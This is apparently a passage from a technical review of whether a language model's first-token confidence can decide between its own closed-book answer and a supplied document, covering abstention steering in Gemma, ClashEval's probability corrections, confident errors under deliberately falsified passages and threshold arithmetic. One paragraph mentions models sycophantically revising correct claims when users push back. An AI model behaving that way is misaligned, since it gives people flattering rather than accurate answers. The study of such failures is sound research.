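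The latitude experiment comes closest to a built-in closed-book switch, because Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of Gemma's answer letter before it saw any advice. They adjusted this probability by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax to bring confidence closer to accuracy. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma shifted sharply at a certain level of confidence from nearly always taking the opposing advice to mostly keeping its choice.

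As when memory conflicts with text, the better choice here is the source more likely to be right. If Gemma's confidence is calibrated, the confidence threshold should therefore equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Best threshold | Gemma's threshold | Gemma's threshold before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.982 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.9997 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99997 |

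Gemma's threshold rises with the reliability of the source, as it should, but it is much too high. Advice that is 50% accurate is worthless on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually followed it unless its own confidence was above 0.77. The last column undoes the scaling, which used a constant of 3.3, and gives the thresholds as raw maximum softmax probabilities. On that scale, Gemma still followed the 50% accurate advice about half the time when its confidence was 0.98.

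These thresholds also qualify the idea that a model must answer first for its confidence to matter, because confidence still mattered a great deal when Gemma's first answer was hidden. The results may differ because Gemma's prompt contained opposing advice with a stated chance of being wrong, whereas the prompts for Jeripity Venkata's models contained a flat opposing assertion with no sign of doubt.

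### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A correlation between confidence and behaviour doesn't show that confidence causes the behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this by intervening, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their experiment tests whether a model answers or abstains, not whether it follows the prompt or its own memory. None of the supplied texts offers a competing answer.

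In phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options. Confidence was the probability of the chosen number at the first token of the answer, again after temperature scaling. In phase 2, the models answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and were told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

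Confidence from phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2 far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Gemma abstained half the time at a confidence of 38.6%, Qwen at 67.5%, DeepSeek at 74.2% and GPT-4o at about 77%. With four options the lowest possible confidence is 25%, so Gemma still answered half the time when it was fairly close to guessing. Its 38.6% is a scaled value, which corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.89 if the other three options share the remaining probability equally.

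The models didn't use their confidence very efficiently. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The AUROC of its confidence on these questions was 0.746. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, keeping the 43% of phase 1 answers with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of roughly 80%. Applying an outside threshold to the same scores can therefore probably raise accuracy more than letting the model decide when to abstain.

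Phase 3 provided the causal evidence. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly did. They averaged the activity for each group and took the difference, then added this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions or subtracted it. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about 67% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence.

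This is good evidence that the internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence in the ordinary sense. The researchers chose the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A direction built from that gap would almost certainly change how often the model abstains, even if it encoded only a preference for option 5, the option to abstain.

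In phase 4, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The researchers estimated how many points of this threshold one point of the model's own confidence could offset. Equal weighting would give 1.0. DeepSeek (1.05) came close, while Qwen (1.49) and GPT-4o (1.80) overweighted their own confidence and Gemma (0.66) underweighted it. When Gemma's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 54%.

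Gemma's 0.66 depends on a specially chosen prompt. With the wording used for the other models, the instructed threshold had no significant effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way probably makes Gemma's own confidence look less important relative to the threshold.

### Reading confidence before the text arrives

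The false-sentence and abstention experiments suggest that confidence influences what a model does, but that a supplied text can override this influence unless the model's own answer is elicited first. Llama and Gemma 3 12B are partial exceptions. When the text overrides confidence, the answer given with the text no longer reflects how sure the model was beforehand. A closed-book measurement recovers that information, so an outside switch can use it.

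Phase 4 of the abstention experiment shows why it matters when confidence is measured. When Kumaran and colleagues measured it after the threshold instruction, it predicted abstention almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.91), and the instructed threshold added very little because the confidence measurement already reflected it. Only the phase 1 measurement kept the model's certainty separate from the effect of the instruction. A supplied document could plausibly affect confidence in the same way, in which case confidence measured with the document in the prompt would partly measure how persuasive the document is.

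After a user replies, a model can also appear more sure by one measure of confidence and less sure by another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several measures through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability of the whole answer often rose on the same turns. Tran didn't measure first-token confidence separately, but expects token entropy to behave like whole-answer probability.

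*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a working system in which the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The record stays with the agent, which later uses it to decide whether to keep a claim or check it again. This may help when a user pushes back without good reason.

A closed-book switch is safer when the measurement is kept out of the conversation. The system can ask the question without the text in a separate call, store the answer and its first-token probability, and then present the text in a fresh prompt. Leaving the closed-book answer in the conversation makes the model less likely to follow the text, whether the text is right or wrong, and the switch no longer has two separate answers to choose between.

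## First-token confidence measured after the model has read supplied text

Confidence measured with the text already in the prompt helps detect when the text lacks the answer, but is much less useful for detecting when the text clearly states a wrong one.

### Changing the text when confidence is low

*First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* uses the maximum first-token probability directly. Its retrieval-augmented system searches 554 documents from 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. The model is Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the test set has 366 multiple-choice questions about telecommunications.

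The method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into chunks of 64 tokens, turn the chunks and the question into numerical vectors, and retrieve the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's.
2. Put the question and between 5 and 35 chunks in the prompt, with or without the text around each chunk, and ask for a single option.
3. Read the probability of each option at the first token, rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, and take the largest as the confidence.
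4. If the confidence reaches a threshold, accept the answer. Otherwise, change the number of chunks or the amount of surrounding text and ask again.

A slower version has no threshold. It tries every setting and keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

| How the system chose the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No supplied text | 51.6% |
| One fixed setting for all questions (14 settings) | 68.0% to 74.8% |
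| Most confident answer across the 14 settings | 77.6% |
| The same, also varying the model that makes the vectors | 78.4% |

Most of the 26.8-point gain comes from giving the model documents. The best fixed setting reaches 74.8%, so choosing by confidence adds at most 3.6 points, or about 13 questions. This comparison slightly understates the method's benefit, because a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. The 14 fixed settings average 70.4%, and choosing among them by confidence adds 7.2 points. Some of this gain may come from combining many answers, and the paper doesn't compare the method with a majority vote over the same runs.

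With a threshold of 0.5 and a single chunk number, about 250 of the 366 questions passed, and more than 80% of those answers were right. When the search covered all chunk numbers, 315 questions passed. In a plot of answer probabilities with five chunks in the prompt, right answers generally had higher values than wrong ones, but the paper gives no averages or AUROC, so the size of the overlap is unclear.

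The threshold result allows a rough estimate of how many of the low-confidence answers were right. With a fixed number of chunks, about 70% of all answers were right, or 256. If at least 200 of those were among the 250 confident answers, at most 56 of the other 116 (48%) were right. Phi-2 got 51.6% of all the questions right without any text, and probably a smaller share of these harder ones. Falling back on memory, as the with-text switch does, would therefore have gained little or nothing here, and it was more sensible to look for better text.

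It was also a safe response because the collection contained only genuine standards. If some documents were false or out of date, the slower version would still favour whichever passages made the model most confident, even if those were the false or outdated ones.

### How far right and wrong answers overlap

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, measured first-token confidence in an older model, Llama-2-7B. They took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of six question sets in which the supplied text contains the correct answer. The maximum first-token probability averaged 0.41 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially. A threshold of 0.8 would have rejected a large share of the right answers.

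Many of the errors were near misses. The first token of the correct answer ranked second to fourth in 43% of errors and in the top ten in 66%. When it ranked second to fourth, it trailed the leading token by an average of only 0.14.

In five of six models, first-token entropy correlated more strongly with answer quality when the model had read the text. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.43 without the text and from −0.22 to −0.53 with it, so higher uncertainty went with worse answers in both cases. Because the text always contained the right answer, an error meant that the model had failed to use it. Low confidence was therefore a sign of such failures, but the experiment can't show what happens when the text is false.

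Huang and colleagues used low confidence to push the model further towards the text, the opposite of what a with-text switch does. At each token, their method computes

$$P' = P + \alpha H_{\text{norm}} U.$$

Here $P$ is the model's original distribution, $H_{\text{norm}}$ is its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $U$ gives weight to words in the text that the model appears to be using, judging by its attention. $U$ has more influence when the model is more uncertain. This method raised the average exact-match rate from 46.6% to 59.5% for Mistral-7B, but only from 57.0% to 59.0% for its instruction-tuned version.

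One of the test sets, NQ-Swap, replaces names in the passages with wrong ones and counts the wrong name as the correct answer. The method raised Llama-2-7B's score there from 36.0% to 53.1%, so the model gave the wrong name more often. As with closed-book confidence, how to act on a given confidence value depends on how reliable the text is.

### The option with the highest probability and the answer the model writes

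Multiple-choice questions suit first-token confidence because each option has its own letter, and a letter is usually a single token. Open answers can share a first token, as New York and New Orleans do, and so can answers from a fixed list. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) had models choose from seven stances, two of which, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree", began with the same token, so it multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by that of the next word. If "Strongly" has a probability of 0.8 and the next word is equally likely to be "Agree" or "Disagree", each stance gets 0.4.

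Even when the options have distinct letters, the most likely letter at the first token may not match the option the model chooses in its written reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these choices for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They told the models to give only one letter and used a trained classifier to identify the option in each written reply. On MMLU, the two methods disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral-8x7B and 51.4% for Llama-2-7B. On survey questions about public issues, the disagreement reached 66.2%.

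Refusals explain part of this. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each one. The prompt also mattered. When it contained a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the wording or the order of the options changed, at least for models whose first-token and written answers often disagreed. Gemma-7B's disagreed 56.8% of the time, and its MMLU score was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Measuring at a later token helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable. The paper used the second token for Llama 2, which begins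 its answers with a space, and the third for Gemma, which usually repeats "Answer:" first.

In later work, Cappelletti and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer models, but that starting the reply with a fixed phrase can greatly reduce it. They measured how often the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the phrase raised this rate from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4-14B, it raised the rate only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

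Llama's most likely letter was still right 63.1% of the time without the fixed phrase, so the relative probabilities of the letters can be informative even when the model is about to write something else. A switch that rescales the letter probabilities, as the telecom system does, should therefore also record their total before rescaling.

Prompts often end with "Answer:", and the result can also depend on whether the software attaches the following space to the prompt or to the answer letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both on 15 models. Attaching the space to the letter usually improved accuracy, by up to 11 points, though the gains on MMLU were below three points. For Gemma 3 4B without instruction tuning, attaching it to the letter also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. For the instruction-tuned version, the gap stayed at about 20 points either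 way.

First-token confidence is harder to fix as a measure for models that reason before answering. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) left them out of its first-token analysis because of habitual openings such as Qwen3-30B's "Okay". Instruction tuning may partly explain why the first token can matter so little. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forcing the base version of Gemma4-31B to start with its 20th most likely token reduced its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 55.3%, while the instruction-tuned version had no comparable drop.

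A mismatch can also make a low-confidence rule look better than it is. Sun's system asked DeepSeek-v3.2 a question again when the model's option probabilities showed uncertainty, which raised accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. On history questions, accuracy rose from 14.4% on the first attempt, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, to 74.5% after the second. A model this strong is unlikely to know so little history. The first attempt probably often failed to register an answer that the model could give, so some of the gain may come from fixing the format.

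### Confidence under misleading text

A correct format doesn't help when the text is false. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic. For 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two standard collections of questions with supporting passages, they had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors.

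Each model answered each question 15 times without text, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. Zhou and colleagues called a model mostly right on a question if more than 60% of its answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. They then looked at the questions on which the text moved the model from mostly right to mostly wrong, or the reverse.

When a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, uncertainty fell, as it should. But when a false passage turned right answers into wrong ones, the distribution of uncertainty narrowed and shifted towards low values in all three models, most of all in Gemma. This measure showed no visible sign of the conflict between the false passage and the right answers the models had given from memory.

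The measure is not the maximum first-token probability. It treats the $K$ largest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$, as amounts of evidence and calculates

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

For logits of 5, 4 and 2, this gives 3/14, or about 0.21. If all three logits rise by 10, the value falls to about 0.07, but the maximum softmax probability stays at 0.71 because the gaps between the logits haven't changed. Zhou and colleagues also averaged over the most certain tokens in each answer, wherever they occurred, so some of those tokens may have been easy continuations of a word.

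One of their examples does give the first-token logits, so the probability can be calculated. They asked Qwen who the president of the United States was. Without any supplied text, it answered Joe Biden, which was correct when its training data was collected. Over the five tokens listed, "Joe" had a probability of about 0.98. After Qwen read a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the first piece of "Oliver" had a probability above 0.999. A switch that measured confidence after the model read the text would have accepted the false name at any ordinary threshold.

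The choice of questions limits how far this result generalises. Zhou and colleagues examined uncertainty only on questions where the false passage had changed most of the answers. They left out cases where the model kept its original answer or gave mixed answers, and confidence is most likely to fall in those cases. The experiment therefore shows that misleading text can produce confident errors, but it does not show what share of errors a threshold would miss.

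As an alternative, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. One version used the activations at the last token of the answer, and another averaged the activations at several tokens chosen by their uncertainty. The table compares the probes' AUROC, averaged over the three models, with that of the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens.

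| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.578 | 0.785 | 0.692 |
| Probe, last token | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.776 |
| Probe, several tokens | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.773 |

The probes did much better on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on mathematics. They added almost nothing on TriviaQA, whose short-answer factual questions are the closest to those a switch would handle. Choosing tokens by their uncertainty gave the same overall average as the simpler last-token probe.

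The logit-based uncertainty score is harder to compare because its AUROC for Gemma on TruthfulQA is 0.790 in the conference paper but 0.489 in the extended version, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025).

These tests appear to use questions without supplied text, so we don't yet know whether a probe would catch the confident errors caused by false passages. A probe also needs labelled training examples and access to the model's activations, which hosted models don't normally provide.

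### Why a copied answer can be confident

The likely explanation is that a model can easily copy an answer from a passage, whether or not the passage is true. *INTRYGUE* (2026) describes the parts of a model, called induction heads, that do this kind of copying. When a token repeats, an induction head predicts the token that followed it earlier. If a passage contains "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" and the model's reply has reached "The capital of Australia is", the earlier sentence makes "Melbourne" easy to predict. If the passage names only one city, most of the probability can go to it.

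This also explains why the results of Huang and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible. Confidence measured after the model reads a passage partly reflects how easily it found an answer there. Low confidence can therefore indicate that the model failed to find the answer in a correct but difficult passage. Confidence can still be high when the passage is clear but false, because the model easily finds the wrong answer.

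Entropy neurons, in the model's last layer, counteract copying. They flatten the distribution over all tokens, much like raising the temperature. For example, halving the logits 5, 4 and 2 lowers the maximum probability from 0.71 to 0.55 without changing the tokens' ranking. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disturbing these neurons changed which source a model used far more than disturbing most comparison neurons did, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It concluded that entropy neurons normally suppress copying from the prompt.

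Some earlier research suggested that induction heads activate entropy neurons, but *INTRYGUE* notes that the evidence came from artificial sequences and short exact repetitions. If this also happens with real documents, copying a correct answer could lower the model's confidence in it, and a with-text switch would reject some good answers. No experiment described here measures how the two effects balance at the first token of an answer.

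The same probability can mean different things before and after a model reads a document. ClashEval measured both and found that the probabilities were skewed when the document was in the prompt, so a threshold chosen on closed-book answers can't simply be reused there.

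## ClashEval: comparing the model's probabilities with and without the document

A system can measure the model's confidence before and after it reads a document and keep the answer with the higher confidence, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) proposed this rule and tested it with deliberately altered documents. The rule made three models of that time more accurate, but later tests suggest that the gain depends on how much the model knows and how often the documents are wrong.

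ClashEval measures confidence as the mean probability of all the tokens in the answer, not as first-token confidence. The two are the same for a one-token answer but can differ a lot for a longer one. If the answer is "Canberra", and "Can" has a probability of 0.71 and "berra" 0.99, first-token confidence is 0.71 and the mean is 0.85.

For numbers, the first token's probability can be less informative than the average over the answer's tokens. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits both 1975 and 1976 into "197" and a last digit. In one ClashEval example, the right answer was 1976 and GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, so all the uncertainty that mattered was in the second token. ClashEval's findings should apply fairly well to first-token confidence for short names, since the first token and the average did about equally well in Yeom and colleagues' closed-book test. The findings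 are weaker evidence for doses, times and dates, and four of ClashEval's six domains have numerical answers.

### Documents with graded errors

Wu and colleagues report that ClashEval has 1,294 questions, although the counts for its six domains add up to 1,278. GPT-4o wrote each question from a source text that contains the answer. The researchers then made several versions of the text, each with a different wrong answer.

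| Domain | Questions | Source | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 10, from 0.1 to 10 times the true value |
| News | 238 | Associated Press, March 2024 | 10, same multipliers |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | 10, same multipliers |
| Dates | 200 | Wikipedia | 10, up to 100 years earlier or later |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | 3: slight, significant, comical |
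| Locations | 200 | Wikipedia | 3: slight, significant, comical |

For a person called Bob Green, the three altered names might be Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

Across ClashEval, models followed the document less often as its answer moved further from the truth. For example, one question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With it, GPT-4o adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document's figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

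Wu and colleagues summarise each model with three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of questions the model answers correctly when at least one source is right.
- **Context bias** measures how often the model adopts a wrong answer from the document when its own closed-book answer was right.
- **Prior bias** measures how often the model keeps its own wrong answer when the document was right. ("Prior" is their word for the closed-book answer.)

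The published figures match an equal mix of questions on which only the document is right and questions on which only the model's memory is right. Each bias is a share of the whole mix, so doubling it gives the rate within its own half. For example, GPT-4o followed the document on 60.8% of the questions where only its memory was right, which appears as a context bias of 30.4%. Accuracy, the two biases and the share of answers that match neither source add up to 100%.

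### What the slopes mean

In all six domains, models followed the document less often when their closed-book probability was higher. Wu and colleagues tested this on the three models that provided token probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B). They sorted the closed-book answers into ten equal ranges of probability and fitted a straight line to how often the model followed the document in each range.

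The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, the model follows the document 31.5 percentage points less often when its closed-book probability is 0.9 than when it is 0.2. At a slope of −0.1, the difference is 7 points.

Confidence had one of its strongest effects on questions about dates and one of its weakest on questions about news. The weak effect for news is unsurprising, because GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of those questions correctly without the document, so it had little knowledge for its probabilities to reflect. When the prompt allowed GPT-4 to use its own judgement, the model followed the document less and its confidence had a stronger effect than when the prompt required strict adherence.

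### The raw comparison and the percentile version

Because confidence influenced the models only partly, Wu and colleagues added an outside rule, which they call token probability correction:

1. Ask the question without the document, and record the answer and its mean token probability.
2. Ask again with the document in the prompt, and record the same two things.
3. If the closed-book probability is higher, give the closed-book answer. Otherwise, give the answer from the document.

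Comparing the two probabilities directly needs no tuning, but it assumes that a probability of 0.9 means the same thing in both prompts, which was not true in ClashEval. Probabilities measured without the document were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those measured with it were bunched near 1. This difference alone gives most answers from the document the higher probability, whatever the question.

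A prompt can have a large effect even without a document. Under the original prompt, Kim and Kang found an average of 0.833 for right answers and 0.658 for wrong ones. The shift between the bare question and the original prompt was more than three times the difference between those averages.

The second version of the rule, calibrated token probability correction, compares percentiles. It ranks the closed-book probability among the model's other closed-book probabilities and the with-text probability among its other with-text probabilities, then uses the answer with the higher percentile.

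Suppose a model answers Canberra with a probability of 0.90, then reads the old encyclopedia entry and answers Melbourne with a probability of 0.96. The raw rule picks Melbourne because its probability is higher. But 0.90 may be higher than 88% of the model's closed-book probabilities, while 0.96 is higher than only 35% of its probabilities with a text. The percentile rule then picks Canberra because 88 is higher than 35.

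Using percentiles can also introduce errors. If the model answers Nur-Sultan from memory with probability 0.90, and Astana with 0.98 after reading the recent news story, the raw rule correctly keeps Astana. But if 0.98 is only at the 60th percentile of with-text values, and 0.90 is at a higher percentile of without-text values, the percentile rule wrongly switches to Nur-Sultan.

Percentiles also remove information about which source is better overall. Both sets of ranks average about 50 by construction, whether the documents are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the two ranks are unrelated, the rule chooses memory half the time in either case. The rule also needs earlier questions to rank against, and the ranks will shift if the new questions or documents differ in kind.

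### Results for three models from 2024

| Model and rule | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, raw | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no correction | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, raw | 59.6% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5, percentile | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3, no correction | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
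| Llama-3, raw | 55.6% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3, percentile | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

The raw rule removed about a third of GPT-4o's context bias but only a ninth of Llama-3's. The percentile rule removed well over half for every model. To check that the percentile rule did more than switch to memory more often, Wu and colleagues replaced answers with closed-book ones at random until prior bias matched the rule's 8.5%. Accuracy was then 57.5%, lower than with no correction, so the probabilities helped identify which answers to replace.

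Other changes achieved similar gains without using probabilities. Claude Opus, the best of the six models tested, reached 74.3% accuracy with no correction. Adding four more documents to GPT-4o's prompt cut the rate at which it followed a wrong document from 58.2% to 38.3%, about the same as the raw rule achieved. However, it also followed a right document less often, 86.8% of the time instead of 90.3%.

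The percentile rule hurt Llama-3 the most. Its prior bias of 18.8%, when doubled, means that it kept a wrong closed-book answer on nearly 38% of the questions where only the document was right. This is probably because only 22.8% of Llama-3's closed-book answers were right, so even a perfect ranking would have to place wrong answers as high as the 77th percentile. GPT-4o got 46.7% right, so a perfect ranking could keep its wrong answers below about the 53rd percentile. A high percentile is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the model is weak.

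Llama-3's accuracy still rose by 14.9 points, partly because the share of answers matching neither source fell from about 21% to 5%. When Llama-3 had garbled the document or given some third answer, the rule could restore a correct answer from memory.

The equal mix of questions also makes the percentile rule look better than it would if the document were right more often. If the answers matching neither source were spread evenly over the two halves, GPT-4o gained about 40 points where only its memory was right and lost about 13 where only the document was right. The rule would then raise accuracy only if the document were the right source in fewer than about 76% of the questions where only one source is right. For Llama-3, the limit is about 70%.

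Many search systems would be well above that limit. If 95% of documents were right and GPT-4o knew 46.7% of the answers, the document would be right in about 96% of the questions where exactly one source is right. At the same rates of gain and loss, the percentile rule would lower accuracy on those questions by about 10 points. This assumes that errors in the documents are unrelated to the model's errors, and the actual loss would depend on how the percentiles shifted with the new mix.

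### The same rules on other questions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, tested both versions on six sets of questions. They paired each question with one right and one wrong document and averaged the accuracy under the two. Unlike ClashEval's accuracy, this average includes questions on which the model's own answer and the document are both right or both wrong. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with the questions the model knew best at the top.

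| Questions | Right from memory | No correction | Raw | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 49.8% | 58.5% | 76.4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 54.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| FreshQA | 32.7% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Mean | 47.4% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

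Both rules helped on the four sets where the model could answer more than 40% of the questions correctly without a document, and hurt on the other two. On ClashEval, the percentile rule raised accuracy with wrong documents from 10.7% to 19.7%. This is about the highest it could reach, since the model could answer only 19.3% of the questions correctly without a document. But the rule lowered accuracy with correct documents from 88.0% to 59.0%.

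Most of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Wu and colleagues, who used nearly the same model and questions, can be traced to the scoring. If half the documents are right and the model answers 19.3% of the questions correctly without a document, the document is the right source in about 81% of the questions where exactly one source is right. That is above the 70% limit estimated for Llama-3, so the percentile rule should lose accuracy. Accuracy actually fell by 10 points, which is more than those rates predict, so differences in the prompts or the ranking probably contributed too.

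Huang, Chen and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. If a model's memory is very accurate and half the documents are wrong, even a closed-book answer with a low percentile may be more reliable than a document answer with a high one, but the percentile rule would still choose the document. The rule has the same flaw with strong and weak memories because a percentile doesn't measure how accurate its source is on average.

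Even the raw rule was very useful for a model with more knowledge. GPT-4o could answer 70.8% of the questions across the six sets from its own knowledge, and the rule raised its average from 53.9% to 73.0%. On ClashEval, where it could answer only 39.0%, the gain was 3.3 points.

For the smaller models, other methods did better than comparing the two confidences. With GPT-4o mini, the raw and percentile rules averaged 58.4% and 61.1%. A prompt that put the question before the document and warned that the document might be wrong averaged 68.9% without using probabilities. A fixed threshold on closed-book confidence alone also beat both rules, for both GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.

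### The October 2026 retest

Pham and Tran, whose main benchmark is GRACE, also ran token probability correction on ClashEval with two newer models. They presumably used the raw version, since they call the method by the name Wu and colleagues gave that version. Their test has 10,942 records, each with a question and one document, and 89% of the documents are altered.

Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. It runs from −100 to 100. A system that answers everything and is right half the time scores 0, as does one that never answers.

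| Model and method | All documents | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correction | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain reader | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, closed-book | −38.3 | −39.1 | −38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, correction | −47.7 | 87.8 | −65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plain reader | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, closed-book | −43.0 | −44.2 | −42.8 |

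The plain reader is the same model answering once, with the document in the prompt. It is instructed not to assume that either the document or its own knowledge is right, and it may reply "INSUFFICIENT".

For Llama, the correction did slightly better than the plain reader on original documents but much worse on altered ones, which are the cases it is meant to fix. If the correction answered every question, its score of −72.9 on altered documents means that about 14% of its answers were right and 86% wrong. The plain reader answered 80% of the questions with altered documents and got 84% of those wrong, so it answered about 13% of all the questions correctly and 67% incorrectly. The two methods therefore gave nearly the same number of right answers, and the plain reader scored higher because it declined to answer the remaining 20%.

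With Qwen, the correction did better on both kinds of document. By the same calculation, it gave the right answer on about 17% of the altered documents, compared with 10% for the plain reader. Qwen's plain reader declined to answer only 8% of those questions, so being allowed to decline helped it much less.

Even a perfect choice between memory and document would score badly on the altered documents. Llama's closed-book answers were right on only about 25% of those records, and on the rest neither source had the right answer. A switch that always answered and always chose the better source would score about −50. The score of −72.9 is well below that, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

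These details explain much of the difference from the 2024 results. Wu and colleagues' figures leave out questions on which both sources are wrong, while Pham and Tran count each of them as a loss unless the model declines. Wu and colleagues also compared corrected and uncorrected answers under the same prompt. In the retest, Pham and Tran used the ClashEval prompts for the correction and their own prompts for the plain reader. Their table has no row for the ClashEval prompts without the correction, so we can't tell from the Llama result whether the correction itself made the answers worse.

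The first retest run with Llama contained 1,992 failed rows and gave an overall score of −46.3. The complete run gave the −55.9 in the table.

The percentile version would probably not have raised Llama's score much. It would have chosen the closed-book answer more often, but about three-quarters of the closed-book answers were wrong too. When both answers are wrong, a system can avoid an error only by declining to answer, and neither version of the rule allows that.

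## Setting the threshold: catching conflicts without losing accuracy on consistent questions

Unlike token probability correction, a switch with a fixed threshold requires someone to choose the threshold. A switch that fires more often overrides more wrong texts but also discards more correct answers. The best setting depends on how often the text and the model's memory conflict, and how often the text is wrong when they do.

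### Answers rescued and answers lost

Let $F_{\text{conf}}(\theta)$ be the share of conflicting questions on which a switch fires at threshold $\theta$, and $F_{\text{cons}}(\theta)$ the share of consistent ones. A with-text switch fires when confidence is below the threshold, so both rates go up as the threshold goes up. With $N_{\text{conf}}$ conflicting and $N_{\text{cons}}$ consistent questions, the net gain in right answers is

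$$G(\theta) = r\,N_{\text{conf}}\,F_{\text{conf}}(\theta) - \ell\,N_{\text{cons}}\,F_{\text{cons}}(\theta).$$

Here $r$ is the share of fired conflicts that the switch rescues, and $\ell$ is the accuracy it loses on each fired consistent question.

The following example uses invented numbers. All the conflicting texts are wrong. When the switch fires, it corrects the answer on 70% of conflicting questions and lowers accuracy on consistent questions by 20 percentage points.

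| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on conflicting questions | 30% | 75% |
| Fires on consistent questions | 5% | 30% |
| Net gain, 200 conflicting and 800 consistent | 42 − 8 = +34 | 105 − 48 = +57 |
| Net gain, 50 conflicting and 950 consistent | 10.5 − 9.5 = +1 | 26.25 − 57 = about −31 |

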